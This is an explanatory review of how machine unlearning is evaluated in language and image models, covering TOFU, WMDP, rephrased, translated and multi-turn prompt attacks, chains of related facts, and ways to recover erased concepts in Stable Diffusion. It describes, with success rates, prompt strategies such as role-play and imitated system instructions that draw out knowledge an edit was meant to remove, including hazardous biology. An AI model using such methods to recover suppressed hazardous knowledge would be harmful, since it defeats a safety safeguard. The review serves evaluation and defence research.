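Both methods suit a company that builds on someone else's model and cannot change its weights. But anyone who has the original model can leave out the added text or vectors, just as they can leave out a filter. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes in-context unlearning as prompt engineering that gives no real privacy. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, both prompt-based methods also answered ordinary questions badly once the forget set grew, while methods that changed the weights did much better.

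### TOFU and its invented authors

For most facts that a model learned from the web, training a control model without them takes too much compute. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A tester fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then makes it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The control is another copy of the original model, fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto test bed for unlearning in language models.

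To compare the unlearned model with the control, Maini and colleagues calculate a Truth Ratio for each question $q$:

$$R=\frac{\text{average of }P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}\text{ over five wrong answers }\hat a}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the exponents adjust for length. One question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is romance. If a model gives the correct paraphrase an adjusted probability of 0.5 and the wrong answers 0.1 on average, $R$ is 0.2, which suggests that the model has learned the answer. If it gives both 0.3, $R$ is 1. Because the ratio uses probabilities and not the model's reply, it can reveal when a model outputs "I don't know" but still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

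Forget Quality compares all these ratios with the control's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D=\max_R\lvert F_{\text{unlearned}}(R)-F_{\text{control}}(R)\rvert$$

and Forget Quality is the test's p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang, Lin and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A second score, Model Utility, combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, using a harmonic mean so that one very bad result pulls the whole score down.

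The table gives Fan, Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 trained to forget 10 authors. The last column shows how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces for retained authors, where 1 is a full match.

| Model | Forget Quality | Model Utility | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
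| Training to say "I don't know" | below 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Never-trained control | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

SimNPO answers questions about retained authors much worse than the control does. Its Model Utility still looks close to the control's because small gains on real authors and general facts partly offset this loss in the combined score.

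A Forget Quality of 0.99 means that the test found almost no evidence of a difference between the two distributions, not that the model has forgotten 99 per cent of the material. A test with few questions is less likely to detect a difference. With two authors and 40 questions, the test's standard formula allows the distributions to lie up to 30 percentage points apart before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 10 authors and 200 questions, the limit is about 14 points. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces gibberish can also score well, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Model Utility is supposed to catch such cases.

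The Truth Ratio uses reworded answers but keeps the question exactly as it appeared in training. A high Forget Quality is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to rephrased questions, and Gupta and colleagues found that models with high scores still revealed most of the facts under adversarial prompts. The models also learned the invented facts in one brief round of fine-tuning. A fact that appeared in thousands of training documents, alongside many related facts, may be harder to remove.

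### WMDP and hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, tests knowledge a model picked up in its original training. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the benchmark's questions asked about neighbouring or preliminary knowledge and removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the more sensitive biology questions private, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in for more sensitive ones, at least in biology.

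Each question has four options, so successful unlearning should bring the score close to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. It should also cause little loss on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. RMU reduced the score of Yi-34B, an open model, from 75 to 31 per cent in biology and from 50 to 29 in cybersecurity, while MMLU fell only from 73 to 71. On a smaller model, three older methods left the biology score at 44 per cent or more and lowered the MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry material, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

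WMDP compares a model's score with chance, not with the score of a model that was never trained on the hazardous material. A model that had read ordinary biology but none of the hazardous papers could probably rule out some wrong options and score above the 25 per cent expected by chance. A score at chance may therefore mean that the edit removed more than the targeted knowledge, which would fit RMU's losses in virology. It could also mean that the edit disrupted how the model answers such questions without removing what it knows.

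*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) concludes that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning worked, because they don't measure what the model writes when it answers freely. Researchers still rely on these scores. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) evaluates its new method on hazardous knowledge by whether the model scores low on WMDP and high on MMLU, both multiple-choice tests.

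## Rephrased, multi-step and translated questions put to unlearned language models

Forget Quality, the main score on TOFU, uses each question exactly as it appeared in training. In an August 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested what happens when the question changes. Microsoft Research publicised the study on 30 November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

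### Forty questions asked in eight ways

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors. They then applied NPO, SimNPO, AltPO or RMU to copies of the model to unlearn two of the authors, about whom TOFU has 40 questions. A second language model turned each question into eight kinds of prompt. A third model, the judge, gave each answer a leakage score between 0 and 1, and an attack counted as a success if the score was above 0.2. The second model rewrote the prompts that failed, which makes the prompts adversarial, although they read as ordinary English.

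The table gives the attack success rates in per cent. Each figure rests on 40 questions, so one question is worth 2.5 points.

| Prompt group | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a role | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Imitated system instructions | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Nearly direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
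| Hypothetical framing | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Step-by-step structure | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Completing a text | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Mean of the eight groups | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

Before unlearning, the average success rate was 87.5 per cent. NPO lowered it by about 15 points and RMU by only 3. The paper's abstract contrasts the range of 72.8 to 84.3 per cent with Forget Quality above 0.91, but only NPO and AltPO (both 0.919) and SimNPO (0.999) scored that high, and their success rates were between 72.8 and 75.3 per cent. RMU had the 84.3 per cent success rate and a Forget Quality of 0.765.

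The most surprising result in the table is that the nearly direct questions, which hardly change the original wording, succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. Either the models often answer the plain question too, despite their high Forget Quality, or the test for success is too lenient. A success rate for the unchanged questions would help to tell which, but the study does not report one.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), whose procedure Gupta and colleagues followed, found that ordinary TOFU questions drew out the answer in at most 4.75 per cent of cases. Prompts found by search did so in 8 to 60 per cent, although the model that wrote them could see the answer. *REBEL* reports a rate of 16.5 per cent for RMU, the second-lowest of its seven methods, whereas RMU has the highest rate in the Amherst study. Compared with that study, *REBEL* used a smaller model, ten times as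 many questions and a judge that accepted only nearly complete answers.

### Guesses, retries and a lenient judge

To check the automatic judge, one of the researchers read ten answers without knowing their scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the model had made up the jobs of an author's parents, calling them an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this answer 0.739, but gave only 0.629 to an answer that reproduced a 27-word reference sentence exactly.

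No threshold would have sorted more than eight of the ten answers correctly, because the correct or partly correct ones scored between 0.190 and 0.953 and the others between 0.150 and 0.739. The researchers chose the ten to cover different methods and prompts rather than at random, so the audit cannot give an error rate for the whole study.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with how much wording each answer shares with its reference, and found a correlation of 0.92 over all 1,280 answers. This shows that the scores are consistent with word overlap, but it is weaker evidence that they reflect factual accuracy. The judge may have scored the sentence with the invented jobs so highly because it was built much like the reference.

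Rewriting failed prompts makes the judge's mistakes more serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong answer has a 20 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold. If the program stops at the first success and allows five tries, a model that knows nothing would succeed with probability

$$1-(1-0.2)^5\approx 0.67$$

A never-trained control would show how large this effect really is. Such a model must exist, since Forget Quality compares the edited model with one that never saw the two authors. But the study gives no attack success rate for it. If the control's rate is $c$, the share of the possible reduction that NPO achieved is

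$$\frac{87.5-72.8}{87.5-c}$$

That is 17 per cent if the control never succeeds, 39 per cent if it succeeds half the time and 84 per cent if it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The same success rates could therefore mean that unlearning nearly failed or nearly worked.

Some of the answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example of a leak from SimNPO is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a stranger could infer from his surname. Another example is that he is male. However, guessing cannot explain the 27-word sentence, or the answer that correctly named his French literary prize. The four methods also mostly leaked on different questions, which is evidence against guessing. The correlations between their leakage scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.29, whereas easy questions should have raised all four scores together. Some of the knowledge clearly survived,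 but how much cannot be determined from the study.

The small forget set also limits the results. All 40 questions are about two people, and the researchers did not run the attacks on the larger sets of 10 and 20 authors. The names of the prompt groups also describe their content only roughly. In the audit, the example labelled multiple choice had become a request for a summary, with no answer options. The low rates for this group are therefore weak evidence that multiple-choice questions make recovery harder.

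### The same fact in another form

ORT, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, varies the form of a question without any search. Its targets are 200 well-known people whom the models learned about in their original training. The questions about each person take four forms: plain, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice, and ones whose answer the model has to spell out letter by letter. A spelled-out word consists of different tokens from the ordinary word, so unlearning may have lowered the probability of one without changing that of the other.

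The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the correct answer, as a percentage of its value before unlearning. Refusal training and DPO used questions paired with refusals as training data, while gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text. ROCR is the remedy Ye and colleagues propose.

| Model and method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
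| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 48.9 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3, ROCR | 71.5 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 42.5 | 41.2 | 3.0 | 54.8 |
| Mistral, NPO | 53.1 | 55.2 | 3.5 | 79.5 |
| Mistral, refusal training | 33.1 | 24.5 | 11.4 | −3.2 |
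| Mistral, DPO | 36.2 | 38.1 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Mistral, ROCR | 59.0 | 44.9 | 18.7 | 22.2 |

Refusal training is the method whose effect on Llama 3 depends most clearly on the form of the question. It more than halved the probability of the answer to a plain question, the form used in training, but hardly affected multiple choice. It also cut the probability of correct answers to plain questions about other people by 48 per cent. The training seems to have taught the model to refuse this form of question as much as to forget a person.

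On Mistral, NPO reduced spelled-out answers by 79.5 per cent for the people it was meant to forget and by 71.6 per cent for people it should have preserved, so the model had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers. For multiple choice, it is fairer to count only the probability above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. By that measure, gradient ascent on Llama 3 removed 31 per cent and ROCR 38 per cent, so most of the knowledge remained.

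ROCR, or rank-one concept redirection, changes what the model retrieves when it reads a name. To make a model forget Stephen King, Ye and colleagues run five sentences that contain his name through it and record the average activation $k$ that the name produces inside an early layer. They do the same for a replacement, such as Donald Trump. If $h_f$ and $h_t$ are the layer's states for King and Trump and $v$ is the old output for King, the desired output is $v_r=v+(h_t-h_f)$. The change $\Delta$ to the layer's matrix $W$ then minimises

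$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)k-v_r\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

where $P$ restricts the change to directions that the activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries do not use. The problem has an exact solution, and one edit takes 21 seconds.

This is close to what UCE does in an image generator, and it probably has the same weakness to prompts that describe the target without naming it. The questions that Ye and colleagues print all contain King's name. A question about "the author of *Carrie*" might not produce the activation that the edit redirects. ROCR also makes the model give false answers. After ROCR redirected King to Trump, the model named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first published novel.

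### Reworded questions about hazardous biology

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods for unlearning WMDP's biology material by altering the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. The changes included turning a question into a conversation or a poem, removing technical terms, translating it, and placing unrelated text before it. Seven of the eight methods withstood all of these changes fairly well, a less alarming result than the title suggests.

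Three of the seven resistant methods kept most of the model's general ability: RMU, PB&J, which edits the model's activations, and representation rerouting. The other four, including TAR, which aims to resist later tampering, scored lower on a short test of general knowledge. Their resistance may come partly from damage to the model.

The exception was ELM, short for Erasure of Language Memory. Its score on the original questions was about 30 per cent, but unrelated text in one language raised it to 57.3 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for the model before unlearning. This restored more than three quarters of the original model's margin above chance. Text in two other languages raised the score to only 39 per cent. Because the unrelated text contained no biology, it cannot have supplied the answers. This is good evidence that ELM had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The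 same happened with ELM on Mistral and Llama 3 models.

RMU's score depends on what the tester does with badly formed answers. On the original questions, only 37 per cent of its answers were a single letter from A to D. The rest were explanations, refusals or gibberish. The same model therefore has three possible scores:

| How the tester scores RMU | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Badly formed answers count as wrong | 14 |
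| The most probable of the four letters, whatever the model writes | 30 |
| Only well-formed answers count | 39 |

The 39 per cent suggests that some knowledge remains, since guessing would give 25. But the model may give well-formed answers mostly to questions that the edit disrupted least, or to questions that require only ordinary biology. When an answer was badly formed, the most probable letter was correct only 25 per cent of the time, so these answers were not simply correct choices in garbled form. Depending on the wording, the share of well-formed answers ranged from 23 to 52 per cent, while the score based on the most probable letter stayed between 27 and 33 per cent.

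RMU therefore resisted rewording here but did badly in the Amherst study, possibly because its designers meant it for a broad field such as biology. There it had to make the model forget two invented authors while preserving what it knew about 198 very similar ones, and the activations for the two groups are probably hard to tell apart. That study also used open-ended answers and a lenient judge.

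### Translated questions

To test whether translated questions bypass an edit made in English, Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven languages and put them to the four edited models without adversarial framing. They counted an answer as a leak if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95 per cent) leaked.

The study gives no results for the translated questions before unlearning, so this low figure does not show that unlearning carried over to other languages. The model had learned the invented facts from English text in one round of fine-tuning, and with 3 billion parameters it might have failed to recall them in Hindi or Arabic even before unlearning.

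The pattern of the results also suggests that the edits had little to do with how much leaked in each language. With all four methods, the leak rate was 10 per cent in German, 5 per cent in Spanish and 2.5 per cent in Chinese. The methods differed only in French, and only by one question, although RMU had leaked far more than NPO in the English attacks. Nothing leaked in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the reference answers stayed in English, the test would miss a correct answer in another script, because the two would share almost no words. Translating the answers back into English before judging them, and running the same test on the original model, would make the result much easier to interpret.

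Jang and colleagues' translation results avoid the problem of word overlap, because the correct letter is the same in every language. On questions in ten languages, RMU and ELM both still scored between 27 and 33 per cent when the most probable letter was taken as the answer. Translation therefore did not recover the knowledge that unrelated text recovered from ELM. How much of this result is due to the edits again depends on how well the original model does on the same translations.

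### Recovery through related facts

Suppose a developer makes a model forget that the Blue Kettle café is in the town of Elmsworth. The model still knows three other facts:

- The Blue Kettle is next door to the clock museum.
- The clock museum is on Lantern Street.
- Lantern Street is in Elmsworth.

Even if the model refuses every question about the café's town, a user can ask about each of these facts and work out the town from the answers. If the model gives each fact correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chain succeeds with probability $0.9^3\approx 0.73$. With a second, separate chain of the same length, the chance that at least one works is about 0.93. To prevent this, the developer would have to break every chain, for instance by also erasing the museum's address, which the developer wanted to keep.

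It is debatable whether this counts as a failure of unlearning. A control model that had never read where the café is, but had learned the other three facts, would allow the same inference. If removal means matching such a control, the edit may have worked perfectly. But a developer who wants the fact to be unavailable, as is usually the aim with hazardous knowledge, has still failed.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on real facts in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In one of their examples, a model might lose the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retain the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. For each of two models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, they chose 200 facts from YAGO, a large public database, that the model had learned. They then asked the edited model yes-or-no questions to find related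 facts that it still accepted with reasonable confidence, and kept chains of up to three steps that led from the subject of the target fact to its object.

A second language model acted as the judge. It saw only these related facts and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the target. If $s$ is the rating before unlearning and $s'$ the rating afterwards, the effectiveness of the edit is the average of

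$$\frac{s-s'}{s}$$

so a fall from 5 to 4 gives 0.2 and a complete loss of support gives 1. The researchers calculated the same quantity for the target fact alone, to represent the usual direct test.

In most of the 40 comparisons, unlearning effectiveness was at least 20 per cent lower when the judge could use related facts. The table gives four of these comparisons, and its last column is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answer stayed the same. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to differ from the original on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere.

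| Model, method and form of the training text | Direct test | With related facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, NPO, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.989 |
| Llama 3, NPO, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| Llama 3, SCRUB, questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 |
| Qwen2.5, SCRUB, sentences | 0.715 | 0.516 | 0.746 |

The largest percentage drops come from edits that had hardly worked in the first place, such as the one in the first row, whose score fell by 94 per cent from only 0.181. Among the 12 edits that scored above 0.6 on the direct test, related facts reduced the score by 2 to 31 per cent. Only two of these 12 left at least 80 per cent of neighbouring answers unchanged. Edits that removed a fact thoroughly therefore usually did so by damaging the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts, which also broke the chains. NPO, in the second row, had the most favourable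 result because it kept most of its effect and did little harm to the neighbouring facts.

Wei, Niu and colleagues inspected the judge's reasoning for 50 targets and found no case where it relied on its own knowledge of the world. Its ratings also correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. But the judge rates how plausible an inference is, so a high rating does not prove the target fact. In one case, unlearning had removed the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still linked the firm to a property company, and the company to the building as its owner. These links make the target fact likely, but the company could have hired a different architect for that building.

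### Questions from another model's reasoning

In *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025) also used related facts, but found them with another language model that retained the material. This helper reasoned step by step about a target, such as Harry Potter's school, and each step became a question for the edited model. Despite the study's title, most of the reasoning took place in the helper, not the edited model.

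The researchers sorted the questions into direct, implied and indirect ones. After unlearning with Opt-Out, which mostly made the model refuse to answer, Llama leaked Harry Potter facts on 62.5 per cent of direct questions, 35 per cent of implied ones and 20 per cent of indirect ones. With WHP, named after an earlier attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter, the figures were 27.5, 37.5 and 40 per cent. Indirect questions were therefore the least effective against Opt-Out but the most effective against WHP. With UnStar, which trains on invented false answers, Llama leaked facts on at most 17.5 per cent of the questions of any type.

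The paper's abstract attributes the 62.5 per cent to WHP, but in the results table it is Opt-Out's figure for direct questions. WHP's overall rate on the forget set was 34 per cent. The paper also gives RMU a failure rate of 100 per cent because its answers were gibberish. Such answers make the model useless but do not reveal the erased fact, so this figure should not count as recovery.

The scoring for direct and indirect questions relied on keywords, which can mislead in both directions. Some questions already contained the word "Hogwarts", so an answer that repeated it revealed nothing. But when a question asked for the name of Harry's school, the WHP model revealed it by replying that it had no information about a school called "Hogwarts".

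### Questions in a conversation

All the tests so far put one question at a time to the edited model. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) studied ordinary conversations, in which a user might question an answer or ask about several things in a row. They used WMDP's biology questions and edited two models with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

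In one test, they told the model that its first answer was wrong and removed that option. This gives the model information, so guessing now does better. A guesser is right a quarter of the time at first and then picks correctly from the three remaining options a third of the time:

$$\frac14+\frac34\cdot\frac13=\frac12$$

In another test, they only asked the model to reconsider, with no hint about whether it was right, so random guessing would still score 25 per cent. In a third, a simulated user first discussed other questions from the same field with the model and corrected its wrong answers. The table gives Llama 3's percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers. The last column is its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, without any earlier conversation.

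| Model | First answer | Wrong option removed | Asked to reconsider | After related conversation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67 | 83 | 66 | 74 | 57 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 26 | 75 | 48 | 31 | 27 |
| NPO with retain loss | 25 | 71 | 53 | 30 | 30 |
| RMU | 27 | 54 | 27 | 25 | 55 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The clearest evidence of recovery comes from the request to reconsider, because it gives the model no new information. The request roughly doubled the scores of the models edited with gradient ascent and NPO. The effect was weaker on the second model, Zephyr, where scores with the same methods reached between 25 and 37 per cent. Earlier conversation alone raised scores by at most about ten points.

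However, after gradient ascent or NPO, Llama 3 also scored close to chance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so these edits had not specifically removed biology. They seem to have broken the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all. Several different edits have exactly the same score of 24.67 per cent in some conditions, as they would if each model always chose the same letter. Removing that letter or asking the model to think again could then let it use knowledge that the edit had not affected. Such a recovery still counts against the edits, since a score at chance had made them look successful. But it does not show how an edit that preserved general ability would hold up in conversation.

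RMU is the better test case because it kept the MMLU score at 55 per cent. The RMU model's biology scores stayed near chance in every kind of conversation. Pan and Wang interpret this partly as rigidity, since the model changed its answer only 18 per cent of the time when they told it that it was wrong. The edit also had a side effect that single questions would not reveal. After a conversation that included biology questions from the target field, the model's MMLU score fell from 55 to 23 per cent, while a conversation about sociology raised it to 61. RMU trains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, and when such text appears in the conversation, the disruption apparently spreads to whatever the user asks next.

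## Tests of whether the concept or fact is still inside the model

When a prompt fails to bring back an erased concept or fact, the model may have lost it, or the prompt may not have reached it. Trying more prompts cannot settle which, because a tester can try only a tiny fraction of what people might write. ESD's edit to remove nudity mostly held against ordinary prompts but mostly failed against UnlearnDiffAtk, even though the model's weights were the same in both tests.

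With white-box access, a tester can bypass text prompts by giving the model a vector that no word produces, having it finish a picture that another model began, examining its internal activity or training it further. These tests reach more of the model than prompts do, but many of them also supply information, such as pictures of the target. If the target reappears, it may have come from the test rather than from the model's memory.

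### Two accounts of what an image edit does

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, proposes two accounts of why an edited generator no longer draws, say, a church. Bayes' rule makes the difference easier to see. The probability of a picture $x$ given a prompt $c$ is

$$p(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the generator draws the picture without any prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ is how well the picture fits the prompt.

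In the first account, guidance-based avoidance, the edit disturbs the second factor. The word "church" no longer steers the generator towards churches, but the generator could still draw one if something else steered it there. In the second, destruction-based removal, the edit lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of churches in general. The prompt still steers the generator towards a church, but the generator can no longer draw one and draws something similar instead.

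The researchers tested seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three artists' styles. The methods were UCE, RECE, STEREO, both versions of ESD, gradient ascent on pictures of the target, and Task Vector. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target. The "learned vector" test uses textual inversion, in which a program adjusts a new text vector until the edited model can use it to reproduce pictures of the target. In the two "completion" tests, the unedited model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model does the rest. The "extra noise" test adds random noise after each step so that the picture can depart from its usual denoising path. The last column shows how often the classifier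 recognised other concepts when the prompt asked for them.

| Method | Name | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned vector | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
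| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

All seven edits look successful when the prompt is the target's name, but the other tests show differences between them. UCE and both versions of ESD fit the first account because the target came back in every one of those tests, although ESD's stated aim matches the second account. Gradient ascent fits the second account best.

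RECE shows most clearly how a prompt search can mislead. The prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk brought the target back in only 7 per cent of pictures, but a learned vector did so in 58 per cent. The results for STEREO and Task Vector don't fully fit either account. STEREO resisted nearly every test except one that started from a picture already ten steps into generation. Task Vector did well in the table, but when the researchers masked part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and had the model fill the gap, it still produced a recognisable version.

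The three methods that resisted best also did the most damage to other concepts. A model that could no longer draw anything would pass every one of these tests, so the low figures for gradient ascent could reflect damage as much as removal. But damage cannot be the whole explanation, because the model still drew other concepts correctly in about half of the pictures and almost never drew the target correctly.

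The completion figures have a different weakness. A picture already has a rough layout after ten steps, so a generator never trained on churches might still turn a church-shaped blur into something a classifier labels a church. The study didn't test such a generator to measure how often this happens. However, the low rates for gradient ascent and Task Vector show that the partial picture alone doesn't force the result, at least in those models.

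The classification rates for the masked pictures are of little use because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part that the researchers had left visible. The rates lie between 62 and 69 per cent for all seven edits, against 78 per cent for the unedited model. CLIP's score for the filled-in area alone is more informative. It fell from 29.5 to 22.7 after STEREO, but only to 26.9 after UCE.

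Ordinary users may see an erased target just by using a common setting that adds a moderate amount of randomness at each step. With that setting, the target appeared in 13 per cent of pictures after ESD-u, 17 per cent after UCE and 20 per cent after ESD-x. These models usually run deterministically after the first random noise, and edited models then almost never drew the target from its name. The extra-noise test in the table adds even more noise and raised the rates further, but it also runs several times and keeps the picture that CLIP scores highest, which would raise the rate somewhat in any model.

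The researchers also sketch a proof that adding noise gives an erased concept a nonzero chance of appearing, but the proof assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model, so it is not evidence that they do.

A final test examines what replaces the target as the edit grows stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one substitute, while ESD produced varied pictures. The two accounts predict this difference, because a generator still steered towards churches should keep producing the same related thing, while one no longer steered that way could produce almost anything. The researchers accept that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. UCE presumably does so because the developer chooses the replacement.

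### Learned vectors, inverted pictures and retraining

*M-ErasureBench* tests ESD, UCE and Receler on ten everyday targets, such as airplanes, using two kinds of input besides prompts. The first is the learned vector. The second is noise found by inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards from a finished picture of the target to find the noise from which the generator would have made it. The generator then starts again from that noise. Image-editing programs use inversion to alter existing photographs.

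When testers had white-box access and used a blank prompt, the target concept appeared in more than 90 per cent of pictures from models edited without adversarial training. The same edits had mostly worked when the prompt named the concept. The paper concludes that the edits disrupt the link between text and image but leave the concept in the model.

For inverted pictures, that conclusion goes too far, because the result is weak evidence about what the model retains. The noise obtained by inverting a picture of an airplane encodes that particular picture, and the paper says that this noise preserves information about the concept. If the same model runs nearly the same steps backwards and then forwards, it should roughly return to where it began, whether or not it ever learned what an airplane is. The result does reveal a gap for a company that offers image editing, because users could upload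 a picture of the erased concept and get variations of it.

Learned vectors raise the same doubt to a lesser degree. People use textual inversion to make a generator draw things that were not in its training data, such as their own belongings, so recovering an erased concept this way does not prove that the model still had it. But a single vector carries far less detail than a picture, so a generator that draws a convincing airplane from a learned vector must already be able to draw most of the airplane's parts.

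The benchmark comes with a defence, IRECE, which finds the area of a half-finished picture where the target is forming and replaces it with noise. In the hardest setting, it reduced how often targets reappeared by up to 40 per cent. However, IRECE uses the unedited generator's attention to find that area, so, like a filter, it protects only while the developer runs the system.

Retraining goes further because it changes the weights. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) lightly retrained models edited with UCE and ESD. One version uses DreamBooth, which ties a new word to a few reference pictures. The other reverses ESD, so that training pushes the model towards the target instead of away from it. They report that erased concepts often came back in convincing detail after very little training, and conclude that both methods suppress a concept without eliminating it.

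Their argument rests on a formal criterion. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of pictures that show the target, and suppose that an edit makes $p_\theta(x\in\mathcal{X}\mid c)=0$ for every prompt $c$ on some list. If a small change $\delta$ to the weights and a different prompt $c'$ give

$$p_{\theta+\delta}(x\in\mathcal{X}\mid c')>0$$

then, by their criterion, the edit did not truly remove the concept.

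A model never trained on the target would often fail this test too. DreamBooth is designed to teach a generator new subjects from a few pictures, so it would work on such a model. The reversed version of ESD has a similar problem, because its formula appears to take the training signal from the original generator, which still contains the concept. Liu and Zhang acknowledge part of the difficulty when they describe a paradox between erasing concepts and personalising models. Retraining would be stronger evidence if the edited model learned the target much faster than a model that had never seen it.

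### Training on some forgotten facts and testing others

Relearning tests on language models have the same problem. If an edited model answers correctly after 50 more training steps on the forgotten material, the training may have recovered knowledge that was still in the model or taught it again. No one knows how few steps would be too few to teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid the problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by never retraining the model on the facts they use for the final test.

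They begin with a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it had been 1949 instead, and that a model had learned this and then unlearned it. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal then means that

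$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the two years are equally likely, the answer contains one bit of information. A standard inequality says that anyone who can use the weights to answer such questions correctly with probability $p$ has shown that they contain at least

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For $p=0.9$ this is 0.53 bits, and for $p=0.5$ it is zero. Any successful method of extraction therefore proves that some information survived, but a failed one proves nothing, because a better method might succeed.

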